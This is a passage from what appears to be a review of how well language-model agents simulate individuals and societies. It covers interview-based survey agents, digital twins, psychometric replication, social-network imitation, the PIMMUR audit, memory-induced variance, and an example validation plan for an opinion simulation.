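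This normalised score is easy to misread. An agent that picks options at random matches 35.2% of answers on the 2026 questions, so it would score about 0.44. The score can also exceed 1.0. Suppose a woman answers yes to a question nine times in ten. If she is asked twice, her two answers agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but an agent that always answers yes matches her 90% of the time, which puts its score above 1.0. The 2026 version reports raw accuracy in the main text and normalised figures in the supplement, which seems wise.

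### From 68.85% to 72.8%

In 2024, GPT-4o agents given participants' interviews and a set of expert notes matched 68.85% of the participants' answers to 177 General Social Survey questions. When the participants answered the questions again, they matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the agents a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Agents given only demographic facts scored 0.71 on the same measure.

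Some of those 177 questions were too easy for an agent with a transcript. Both the GSS and the interview ask whether the respondent's mother worked for pay for at least a year while they were growing up. The GSS also asks for the respondent's star sign, which an agent can work out because the interview asks for a date of birth. For the 2026 version, Park and colleagues screened all 54,694 pairings of a GSS question with an interview question and dropped 27 GSS questions. The table gives both models' accuracy on the remaining 150.

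| What the prompt contains | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| The person's own short paragraph | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

The participants' own test-retest agreement on these questions was 79.5%. With Opus, agents given the interview score nine points higher than agents given only demographics. Agents given both the interview and survey answers close about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic agents and the participants' own consistency. The short paragraph adds no accuracy. One participant's paragraph is mostly about sports, restaurants, family and friends, which probably reveal less about a person's politics than the five demographic facts do.

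The 2024 version concluded that interviews were better than surveys, because agents with survey answers had a normalised accuracy of only 0.76. In the table, the two are level. A likely reason is that the survey agents could see more of each person's answers. In 2024, the program hid every answer in the same category as the question. In 2026, it hid only the answer to that question, so an agent predicting someone's view of sex before marriage could see the same person's view of sex between young teenagers. The newer model doesn't explain the change, since interviews and surveys are nearly level with GPT-4o as well. The 2026 rule is a fair test for filling gaps in a survey that people have mostly completed, but the 2024 rule is more realistic for a question on a new subject.

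The most accurate program was Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model that the researchers fine-tuned on participants' answers. It reached 75.2% with the interview and survey answers in its prompt. But its training included participants' answers to the target questions, which nobody would have for a new question. When such answers exist, much simpler methods also do well. A classifier using decision trees reached 72.6% without the interview. Trained on only 200 people's answers to the target question, it still reached 69.8%, about the same as Opus with a two-hour interview.

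### Dropping the expert notes

The 2024 agents used expert reflections and step-by-step reasoning, but the 2026 agents use neither. Park and colleagues write that they left out the reflections because "they did not impact performance", and that GPT-4o had needed them because it was a weaker model. Their published test, on 64 participants, compared six settings that varied how long Opus reasons and whether the prompt asks for written reasoning. Accuracy was between 72.3% and 72.4% in all six, but the test did not isolate the effect of the reflections.

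The headline figures can't isolate the effect of the notes either, because the model, the prompt and the questions all changed at once. The table removes the difference in questions. Going from demographics to an interview there adds 9.4 points with GPT-4o and 9.0 with Opus. If the notes had added much that a model couldn't get from the transcript alone, the gain should have shrunk more without them. But Opus may make the inferences that GPT-4o needed notes for. Testing this would require running both models on the same transcripts with and without the notes.

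Even a clear negative result wouldn't apply to Smallville, where the memory stream is too long for the prompt and reflections help make up for that.

### How much of the interview matters

Agents seem to need much less than two hours of interview. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which kept about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. Because the deletions were random, what remained probably still touched on most subjects. A real 24-minute interview might do worse, because it would have covered little beyond the person's life story and family.

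Bullet-point summaries did even better, at 68.7%. They keep the facts but remove the person's way of speaking, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the facts people gave.

To find out where the correct answers come from, the researchers had Opus read 200 transcripts and label each GSS question. The transcript stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions and gave reasonable grounds for inferring another 31%. One participant had been on disability for about 17 years, so presumably had no supervisor at work. Another was very liberal on almost everything, which strongly suggests their view of the death penalty. The transcripts covered 70% of the questions about facts and habits, but only 26% of those about political attitudes. On the questions that the transcript neither answered nor clearly implied, the interview agents were still 5 points more accurate than the demographic ones. Some of that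 advantage may come from clues the labelling missed, as the same model labelled the questions and answered them as the agents.

*InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) studied people with far more recorded material, so choosing what to include matters again. The study collected 23,536 interviews with 1,000 public figures, an average of 11.5 hours per person, and split them into 671,424 question-and-answer pairs. Agents answered questions from the most recent fifth of a person's interviews using only the older ones. The table shows results for 100 of these people, with GPT-4.1 generating the answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging them on the first two measures.

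| Material in the prompt | Similarity to the real answer (1–5) | Answers contradicting known facts | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 2.21 | 19.9% | 85.9% |
| Long Wikipedia extract | 2.19 | 18.6% | 85.9% |
| 100 exchanges in date order | 2.50 | 16.2% | 87.3% |
| 100 exchanges closest to the question | 2.61 | 14.9% | 87.7% |
| 1,000 exchanges in date order | 2.62 | 12.4% | 89.3% |

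Agents given 100 exchanges retrieved for relevance came as close to the real answers as agents given 1,000 exchanges in date order. The longer record did better on facts, with fewer contradictions and more correct multiple-choice answers, but all three judging models scored the retrieved exchanges higher on preserving personality. In a comparison judged by GPT-4o, 100 random exchanges improved similarity less than half as much as 100 relevant ones.

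These gains may understate how much memory helps when an agent simulates an ordinary person, because the model already knows a lot about celebrities. Given only a name, it answers 85.9% of the factual questions correctly (first row). The absolute scores also depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4o found contradictions in 7.1% of the name-only answers, while Claude found them in 19.9%. When the automatic scores for two answers differed by a single point, human annotators agreed with the ranking 45.6% of the time. An average over 30,355 questions can still be informative, but small differences deserve little weight.

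Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on the interviews, separately for each person. Compared with putting 100 exchanges in the prompt, this improved the match in personality from 74.8% to 77.8%, but contradictions rose from 13.8% to 16.6%. Fine-tuning worked better in the GSS study, probably because that model still had the person's transcript in its prompt.

### Personality and economic games

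The GSS mostly covers circumstances and opinions. Park and colleagues also gave participants and agents a 44-item personality questionnaire and five economic games played for real money. The questionnaire measures five traits, such as extraversion, on a scale from 1 to 5. The errors in the table are average distances between the agent's scores or choices and the person's own, with the games rescaled to a 0–1 range.

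| | Personality: correlation | Personality: error | Games: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Agents built from richer accounts predicted personality more accurately. The demographic agents had the same error as a program that gives everyone the sample average. The agents with both sources closed about half the gap between that error and the participants' own consistency.

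The correlations make the agents look better at capturing differences between people than they are. For each participant, the researchers correlated the five trait scores with the agent's five scores, then averaged the results. An agent can score well by reproducing the typical pattern, such as most people rating themselves higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism. Predicting which participants are more neurotic than others is harder. When the researchers instead correlated scores across people, one trait at a time, the correlation was 0.56 for the interview agents and 0.86 for the participants' retest.

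In the games, richer accounts did not reduce the error. In one game, a player divides $5 with a stranger, and in another, four players each decide how much of $4 to put into a common pool that is doubled and split equally. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and no prompted agent did meaningfully better. Across people within each game, the correlation rose from 0.04 with demographics to 0.11 with an interview, so the transcript helped slightly in predicting who gives more. The participants' own retest correlation was 0.44. The 2024 agents had the same problem, which suggests that the missing information isn't in the interviews. No transcript stated how the person would play, and Opus found grounds for an inference in only 5.5% of cases.

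### Accounts of one thing, questions about another

The games are an example of a wider problem, in which agents are asked about subjects that the person's account doesn't cover. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Each agent's prompt contained one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The researchers then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, and gave GPT-4.1 agents the same tasks.

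Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the agent's, with distance measured as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the agent answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

| What the prompt contains | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
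| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers made almost no difference to accuracy, although they raised the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Agents with only demographics might answer 3 for both, while agents with the full account might answer 3 and 5. The average error is 1 point in both cases, but the second pair is in the right order. Agents with the full account could therefore help identify which people are more likely to buy a product, even if they are no better at predicting any one buyer's answer.

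The correlation of 0.197 is well below the 0.78 for personality in the 2024 results. Much of the gap arises because the 0.78 is an average of correlations within each person, while the 0.197 is a correlation across people. Measured across people, the 2024 interview agents' correlations range from 0.11 on the games to 0.56 on personality.

The remaining difference probably has more to do with the questions than with the model. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and no setup got above 0.232. They then gave a conventional statistical model the same background information and trained it on up to 650 participants' answers to each target question, but it stayed below 0.29. If a model trained on hundreds of people's answers to a question can't predict the next person's answer much better, the background information doesn't contain that answer. Park and colleagues accept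 a version of this, writing that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth conducting to predict exercise habits.

They also repeated one of Peng and colleagues' tests, which checks whether an agent resembles its person more than it resembles the bare model. In the digital-twin study, the full agents were closer to the bare model. In the GSS study, the demographic agents were also closer to the bare model. They agreed with an agent that had no information 75% of the time and with their own person 61% of the time. Agents given an interview and survey answers were closer to their own person, agreeing with the no-information agent 64% of the time and with their person 73% of the time.

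Accuracy also varies between groups. Peng and colleagues found that their agents were better at imitating people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The 2024 interview study reported that interviews narrow such gaps. In the 2026 analysis, adding both interview and survey answers cut the accuracy gap between political groups from 7.9 points to 5.2, the same as the gap in the participants' own consistency. But the interview alone didn't significantly narrow the political gap, and it widened the gap between racial groups from 1.8 to 3.6 points.

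Three of the interview study's authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the analysis afterwards.

### Eight distortions

A researcher studying a population cares less about each person's answers than about averages, spreads and relationships. The 2026 version measures eight ways in which simulated samples differ from real ones. The last column shows the share of the demographic agents' distortion that interviews and survey answers removed.

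| Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and survey | People | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between distributions (answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Variation along one dominant dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
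| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Lean towards the choice that earns most | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The second row means that the demographic agents' answers had a standard deviation 0.70 times that of the participants' answers. For the agents given both sources, the ratio was 0.87, which closes 57% of the gap (0.17 of 0.30). The narrower spread mostly leaves out people with unusual views. Suppose real answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. About 4.6% of people are then more than 2 points from the average. At a spread of 0.87, about 2.2% of agents would be that far from the average, or half as many, and at 0.70 about 0.4%, or a tenth as many.

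The effect sizes come from five experiments. In one, participants read about a nursing-home employee who switched patients' medications, either on purpose or by accident, and then chose a task. Those who read the deliberate version were more likely to choose a task about blame. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.41 for people, 0.81 for agents with both sources and 2.52 for demographic agents. Across the five experiments, the median exaggeration was 4.9 times for agents with both sources and 8.2 times for demographic agents. The agents' answers varied less than people's, which inflates d and accounts for 37% of the exaggeration in agents with both sources. The rest comes from larger differences between the groups.

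A real experiment planned from these simulations would have too few participants, because the simulated effects are larger than the human ones and the number of people needed is proportional to 1/d². For the medication study, the experiment would need 94 participants per group based on the human effect, but only 25 based on the better agents' effect. For a study of how power affects trust, the numbers are 145 and 8.

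The 2024 version emphasized a more favorable figure, a correlation of 0.98 between the agents' five effect sizes and the participants'. That correlation depended heavily on the medication study, for which the 2024 version reported a human effect of 9.45, more than ten times the next largest. The 2026 version reports the same effect as 0.41, as noted above. Without the medication study, the 2024 correlation would have been about 0.75, from only four experiments.

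### Right about each person, wrong about the population

Accurate predictions of individuals can produce a simulated population that varies too little. Suppose people's scores on a question have a standard deviation of 1, and the best predictions from their accounts correlate with those scores at 0.7. The best prediction for each person is the average score of everyone with a similar account. These averages leave out differences that the accounts don't reveal, so their standard deviation is only 0.7. Their average squared error is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. Adding a random amount to each prediction could restore the full spread, but it would double the squared error to 1.02. The same reasoning explains why simulated attitudes correlate too strongly. If a model predicts someone's views on guns and on school prayer from the same fact about their ideology, the two predictions will correlate more strongly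 than the real views do.

In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, using a European survey of health and retirement. The agents ran on Qwen3-14B and were given either seven demographic facts or about 175 survey answers. One question asked how likely respondents were to be working full-time after the age of 63. A conventional program trained on other respondents' answers predicted individuals' answers best, with a correlation of 0.44, against 0.28 for the agents with survey answers and 0.08 for those with only demographic facts. But it was the worst at matching the distribution of answers across the population, with a total variation distance of 0.60, against 0.33 for the agents with survey answers and 0.49 for the demographic ones.

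The survey answers reduced this distance from 0.42 to 0.28, averaged over 15 questions. That agrees with the GSS results, though the evidence isn't entirely independent because the two studies share two authors.

A better distribution didn't guarantee the right relationships between variables. Garzón and colleagues also tried to reproduce a study of 270 US adults, which found that retirement saving depends on financial knowledge, attention to the future and risk tolerance, and on interactions among the three. They conclude that only the agents with survey answers reproduced the interaction among all three. Those agents did reproduce it, but at about half the original strength (−0.09 against −0.19). They also got two other interactions wrong. The interaction between risk tolerance and attention to the future had the opposite sign (−0.09 instead of 0.13), and another interaction was statistically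 significant in the agents although the original study had found none.

### Knowing too much

Richer accounts reduced every distortion except the agents' tendency to choose the option that earns the most money, which Park and colleagues call hyper-rationality. Fine-tuning didn't remove this tendency either, and it produced agents that contributed too much to others and nearly all gave the same answer.

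A similar problem occurs on questions with a correct answer. One question in the retirement survey is how much €2,000 will grow to after two years at 10% interest. The demographic agents nearly always gave the correct answer, €2,420. Real respondents often don't know, or forget the interest on the interest. The agents with survey answers made more of these mistakes but were still far too accurate. Peng and colleagues' agents also tended to answer factual questions perfectly.

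A model's knowledge of psychology can produce the opposite error. People tend to stick with a preselected option. Peng and colleagues found that their agents showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment, which was probably in the model's training data, but not in a new experiment designed to test the same effect.

An account can add facts about a person to the prompt, but the model still has everything else it learned in training. People seldom mention what they don't know, so a life story does little to stop the model from using knowledge the person lacks. Park and colleagues suggest supplementing people's accounts with records of their behavior, such as their everyday computer use.

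## Validity: when agents stand in for a society

The agents built from interviews each answered surveys alone. Many researchers instead let agents argue, trade or follow one another online, and treat the group's behavior as evidence about real groups. This adds a source of error, because agents respond to one another's mistakes.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, judge such simulations by their operational validity, meaning whether the output is accurate enough for the intended purpose in the situations the simulation is meant to cover. A simulation can therefore be valid for one purpose but not another. The spread of Isabella's invitation is realistic enough for a game, but a health department couldn't use it to predict how fast a rumour will travel.

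The check also has to match the simulation's purpose. If a simulation is meant to show how a news feed affects arguments online, checking that the agents write like real users helps little. Larooij and Törnberg would instead check what the agents share and whom they follow. They also expect researchers to use human data and report more than one run.

### From plausible agents to a society

Many simulations rely on an argument like this:

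1. The agents act plausibly.
2. Agents that act plausibly also interact as people do.
3. So what the group does tells us about society.

Calling an agent's behaviour plausible usually means that somebody found it convincing, which is what the Smallville ratings measured. But an agent can be convincing without resembling the people it stands for. A defender can reply that researchers can instead compare what agents write with real people's posts or answers, and train the agents until the two are close.

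Even agents that pass such a comparison might not interact as people do. Isabella's habit of agreeing is harmless in one conversation, but it could change a whole village if every resident had it. The best reply is that a group outcome may depend on only a few features of individual behaviour, as the movement of a flock does. *Testing, not presuming, adequacy* (2026) takes roughly this position. It uses personas to generate networks, evaluates only the networks, and makes no claim about whether the individual agents behave realistically. This is consistent, but it gives up the first step of the argument, so the evidence has to be a match between the simulated group and a real one, however plausible the agents are.

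A match at the group level doesn't identify the cause, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. For example, about as many residents came to the party under Itkin's two simple rules as under the full Smallville design. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) defends simulations as a way to compare candidate mechanisms. This is a reasonable use, but it shows only which mechanisms can produce a pattern among agents, not which of them operates among people.

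### How researchers checked 35 simulations

Larooij and Törnberg searched the Scopus database in March 2025 and found 209 papers, then looked for more in the reference lists. They kept papers in which language models generate the behaviour of several interacting agents and the stated aim is to reproduce human social behaviour. This left 35, including the Smallville study. They excluded the interview study because its agents don't interact. They acknowledge as a limitation that one person did all the classifying.

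Twelve of the 35 papers used judgments by people or language models as a main check. Fourteen compared their results with well-known social patterns, such as echo chambers, usually without a numerical benchmark, and twelve checked them against human data. These counts overlap because a few papers had more than one main check. Larooij and Törnberg count 22 papers that relied mainly on subjective checks and 15 that used nothing else. Most papers reported a single run.

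The authors see some progress, since about half of the papers included an objective comparison, whereas older agent-based models often relied on informal arguments. But they think language models make the old problem of validation worse. The models are opaque and unpredictable, and they exaggerate stereotypes when they imitate social groups. Because their training data includes social science literature, they may reproduce a published finding instead of generating it through interaction, a problem researchers call data leakage. Their behaviour can also become erratic in unfamiliar situations, which new policies often create.

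Agent-based modellers have traditionally made simulations useful either by fitting a detailed model to data or by building one as simple as Schelling's, so that it is easy to see how the result arises. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language-model simulations currently have neither a close fit to data nor a mechanism simple enough to follow.

Cost helps explain the single runs. Larooij and Törnberg consider 100 agents that each interact 10 times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the model. With 100 tokens in and 100 out per call, a run would cost $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 on GPT-4.1. Testing ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 on the cheapest model and $100,000 on GPT-4.1. The paper gives the GPT-4.1 total as half a million dollars, which doesn't follow from its own prices.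 Prompts with retrieved memories are also much longer than 100 tokens. With 2,000 tokens in per call, a run on the cheapest model would cost $24 instead of $5.

### A personality test for 310 agents

Agents that are each coherent can still form an unrealistic population. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) tested this in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* by repeating a 2004 personality study. In the original study, 310 people rated how well each of 1,710 adjectives described them. The original researchers then used factor analysis, which groups adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together, and found six groups, now known as HEXACO: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness.

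Mercer and colleagues gave the adjectives to 310 GPT-4 agents. GPT-4 also wrote the agents' biographies, with occupations chosen to match the census for England and Wales. When the researchers extracted six factors, only three were coherent, and these resembled honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness. Ten factors gave the best result, with an average Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistently people rate the adjectives within a group, with a maximum of 1) of 0.73. Emotionality split into three factors, one of them mostly about masculinity and femininity. Two other factors had no clear human counterpart.

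The number ten is less certain than the difference itself. Several factors in the smaller solutions had negative alphas, which often happens when a factor contains opposites, such as "messy" and "overneat", and neither is reverse-scored. This may have made those solutions look worse than they were.

The agents were also too uniform. All 310 gave the same rating for "homicidal", "lewd", "illiterate" and four other adjectives, probably because of safety training.

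The result depended on how the biographies were written. An earlier population, made with a slightly different prompt, consisted mostly of professionals. Its best solution had eight factors, and none of them was honesty. Mercer and colleagues think this is mainly because GPT-4 had given these agents only mild faults, such as bad time management. A simulation of fraud or gossip that used this population would have had hardly any variation in honesty.

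It also depended on the model. The researchers had four models answer a standard HEXACO questionnaire as the people in the first set of biographies, then compared the scores with GPT-4's adjective ratings. The average correlation was 0.77 for GPT-4 itself and 0.75 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 0.22 for the small model Llama 3.2. The same biographies can therefore produce different personalities on different models.

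### Imitating users of X

In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025), Münker, Schwager and Rettinger compared agents with real users of X, formerly Twitter. They argue that researchers should measure how far each part of a simulation departs from reality and report that error next to any finding. If a simulated network becomes more hostile, for example, readers need to know how closely the agents' replies resemble real ones.

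The researchers collected posts by members of the US and German national parliaments from the first half of 2023, along with replies from ordinary users. They had a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, generate posts and replies from prompts containing information about the user, such as earlier replies, both with and without fine-tuning on real posts and replies. The table shows the results for replies. BLEU measures how much the wording overlaps with the real reply, from 0 to 1. Embedding distance measures how much the content differs, so lower is better.

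| Replies | BLEU | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| English, prompt only | 0.019 | 2.01 |
| English, fine-tuned | 0.239 | 1.43 |
| German, prompt only | 0.005 | 3.86 |
| German, fine-tuned | 0.021 | 2.89 |

Fine-tuning helped a great deal in English, but the fine-tuned German replies were still further from the real ones than the English replies were without fine-tuning. A separate program that predicted whether a user would reply to a given post was right 97.8% of the time in English and 70.5% in German, where guessing would give 50%. The English figure is probably too high, because the researchers treated every post without a reply as one the user had chosen to ignore, although the user may never have seen it.

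Münker and colleagues conclude that researchers should run a simulation only in the setting where they have checked it. Their results support this well, since the same method worked in English and largely failed in another language. Their broader claim, that prompting alone is often not enough, has weaker support because they tested only one very small model. They also modelled only the most active users and single replies, so even the English result doesn't show that a long exchange between agents would stay realistic.

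### Groups that start like people and end differently

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested whether agents stay realistic as they interact. In one of its five games, four players receive 20 points per round and decide how much to put into a shared pool. Over ten rounds, people's contributions typically fall from about half of their points to about 15%.

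Eight of the 11 models with enough data matched people's contributions to within 10% of the endowment in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven models ended by contributing more than at the start, and only one showed the decline seen in people. In an old rule-based model, where players contribute if others do, contributions fell from 48% to 7%. People contribute more in this game when they can pay to punish one another, but for four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, punishment lowered the final contributions.

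A researcher who looked only at the first round would have found most of these agents realistic. The models were open-weight and had at most 32 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger and might do better. But size alone wouldn't explain the failure, because the far simpler rule-based model did show the decline.

Personas can cause a similar problem in a social network. Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, used GPT-4o mini to simulate 500 users of a Twitter-like site. The personas came from a US election survey and included lists of people and groups that the agent "loves" or "hates". With these personas, agents formed almost no ties across party lines. On the real Twitter, 20% to 33% of ties crossed party lines.

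Michailidis and Santos then removed the lists, the party labels and the past votes, one after another. Removing them from the agents' own prompts produced significantly more cross-party ties, while removing them from the public profiles that other agents saw made no significant difference. Michailidis and Santos think the model treats persona statements as instructions. A real Democrat may dislike Donald Trump and still follow a Republican colleague, but an agent whose prompt names the people it hates tends to act on that every time. The results are preliminary and come from one model.

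### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) is a much larger review, covering 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. It tests them against six principles whose initials spell PIMMUR. The last column gives the share of simulations that met each principle. These shares are probably too high, because the researchers left out cases where a paper didn't give enough information.

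| Principle | What it requires | Met by |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | The model can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
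| Realism | The researchers compare the result with human data, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

Only 14 simulations, or 2.4%, met all six.

To test unawareness, the researchers gave each simulation's instructions to six recent models and asked them to infer its purpose. The models were right 65.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% in an earlier pilot with 39 papers and older models. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the papers differ, but it makes sense that better models recognize more experiments, so this problem is likely to grow as models improve.

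An agent that can guess an experiment's purpose when asked may not act on that guess, just as people can recognize a famous experiment and still behave normally. However, there is some direct evidence that agents do act on it. In a simulation of friendships and enmities, agents often mentioned the relevant theory, by the psychologist Fritz Heider, in their reasoning before deciding how to treat one another.

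The same six models judged that 50.6% of the prompts steered agents towards the result. Steering is therefore common, but the percentage is a rough estimate. The models disagreed widely, with GPT-5.6 flagging 72% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. Their agreement with human judgments on a sample of 33 simulations was moderate (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models also tended to object to ordinary personality descriptions, which the human judges considered necessary.

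The researchers then re-ran five published experiments with the faults removed.

| Experiment | What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Agents who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies | Added personalities, and let agents infer relationships from conversation | Groups that fitted Heider's theory and a later extension of it fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
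| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass on messages accurately | Messages changed faster along the chain |
| Herd effect | Replaced a count of others' answers with a discussion | Agents gave in less, and in some settings not at all |
| Network growth | Replaced friend counts with conversations | A few agents still collected many of the friends |

The fake-news result is the clearest. The researchers removed a single instruction and found that part of the published effect came from agents following the prompt. A 16-point gap remained when they reworded the prompts.

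The re-runs on friendship and herding changed more than one thing. In the herding re-run, agents may have conformed less because a discussion is longer and less explicit than a sentence stating that ten others chose B, making it harder to tell what the others thought. In the friendship experiment, the researchers tested some of the changes separately. Letting the agents interact made almost no difference, while adding personalities lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 points and hiding the purpose lowered it by 26.

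Correcting the telephone game may have made its agents more like people, who also distort rumours. The network result held in the re-run, but with 300 agents instead of 2,500, a difference would be harder to detect. The re-runs of the fake-news, telephone and herding experiments used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini, and the friendship experiment used Llama 3. These re-runs are good evidence that the published effects depended on the design, but they don't show what current models would do.

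### Why memory makes validation harder

Most simulations in the audit satisfy the memory principle, but the principle only requires agents to keep some information, not the information a person would keep.

A memory module has many settings that no theory determines. In Smallville, these include how fast recency fades, the three weights in the retrieval score, the total importance that triggers a reflection, and the number of records, questions and conclusions in each round. Trying three values for each of these eight settings gives 6,561 combinations. A researcher who keeps adjusting them can probably find one that matches a known result, but the match is weak evidence about why people behave that way. The choice of memory design can also affect the conclusion, as it did when agents with a condensing memory ended up more polarized than agents with a simple one.

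Memory can also make a single run less reliable. If Maria happens to praise Sam early on, other agents may store the remark, repeat it and draw reflections from it. In another run, she might talk about chemistry instead. In the fake-news re-runs, the share of believers under the original prompt averaged 56%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points across 18 runs. Some of that variation came from using six different news items. Even so, a researcher who did only one run could easily have concluded that hardly anyone believes fake news, or that nearly everyone does.

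Data leakage can last longer in an agent with a memory. If the model recognizes an experiment and the program saves the model's reasoning as a reflection, the expected result can reappear in later prompts, even if researchers hide the experiment's purpose from then on.

Finally, an interview with an agent partly measures which memories the program retrieves. Suppose Klaus has ten memories about Sam, six favourable and four critical, and only three fit in the prompt. If the program picked three at random, all three would be favourable one time in six (20 of 120 possible selections), and at least two would be critical one time in three (40 of 120). Klaus could praise Sam in one interview and criticize him in the next without having had any new experience. Retrieval isn't random, but rewording the question can also change which memories are selected. People's answers also depend on what comes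 to mind, so some variation is realistic, but it becomes a problem if a researcher reads it as a change of opinion.

### A test plan for one opinion simulation

Suppose a town council wants to know whether two weeks of online discussion would change residents' support for closing the main street to cars. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps would suit many opinion simulations.

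1. **Set the purpose and the pass mark.** The simulation should predict the change in average support, on a scale from 1 to 7, to within 0.2 points. It should also predict the change in the standard deviation to within 0.15. The researchers publish both limits before they start.
2. **Collect human data and hold some back.** Four hundred residents answer a survey, discuss the plan in 40 groups of ten, and answer again. Another hundred answer twice without any discussion, which shows how much answers vary anyway. The researchers build agents from the first survey. They use 20 groups to choose settings and don't look at the results of the other 20 until the end. The discussions should take place after the models' training, so that no model can have read about them.
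3. **Add simple baselines.** One set of agents keeps its personas but has no record of the discussion beyond the latest message. The researchers also compare the results with a forecast that nobody changes their mind, and with a rule that moves everyone a fixed fraction towards the group's average.
4. **Vary the memory.** The program retrieves 5, 10 or 20 memories, with or without reflections, and with slow or fast fading. This gives 12 versions.
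5. **Use several models and repeat the runs.** Three models from different developers run each version ten times, which makes 360 runs. The agents without memory add 30.
6. **Look for leakage and steering.** The researchers ask each model to guess the study's purpose from the prompts, and remove any sentence that suggests an answer. They also run a version in which nearly all the arguments are against the closure. If support rises there too, the result probably comes from the model's own leanings.
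7. **Separate recall from opinion.** Each agent answers three wordings of the question, and then answers them again with the same memories fixed in the prompt. If the answers agree only when the memories are fixed, retrieval is causing the variation.

Suppose each run takes 8,000 calls, each with 3,000 input tokens and 150 output tokens. At GPT-4.1's June 2025 price, one run would cost about $58 and all 390 about $22,500, not counting the extra calls for reflections and interviews. That is a lot for a university group, but the runs would test the memory design as well as the result.

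The researchers then use the first 20 groups to choose one memory version for each model, and run each chosen version ten times on the groups they held back. The results might look like this:

| | Change in average support | Change in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Model A without memory | +0.28 | −0.60 |
| Model A with memory | +0.33 | −0.15 |
| Model B with memory | +0.62 | −0.20 |
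| Model C with memory | −0.05 | −0.45 |

Model A with memory is only 0.03 points from the residents' average change, but the researchers have to allow for chance. If its ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard error of 0.2/√10, or 0.063. If the residents' average has a standard error of 0.07, the standard error of the difference is √(0.063² + 0.07²), or about 0.094. The 90% interval for the difference is 0.03 ± 1.645 × 0.094, or from −0.12 to 0.18. All of it lies within 0.2 points of zero, so the simulation passes. Bin Tareaf used the same kind of test. This test is stricter than finding no significant difference, which a researcher can achieve by collecting too little data.

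Model A predicts the average opinion equally well with or without memory, but without memory its agents' opinions are far too alike. A researcher who had checked only the average might have wrongly credited the memory module for the model's accuracy.

Models B and C fail. The council could use model A, with these settings, for similar discussions among similar residents. But the council would have no grounds to claim that language-model agents in general predict how opinions change, or to forecast support a year later.

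### Pilot studies and substitutes for people

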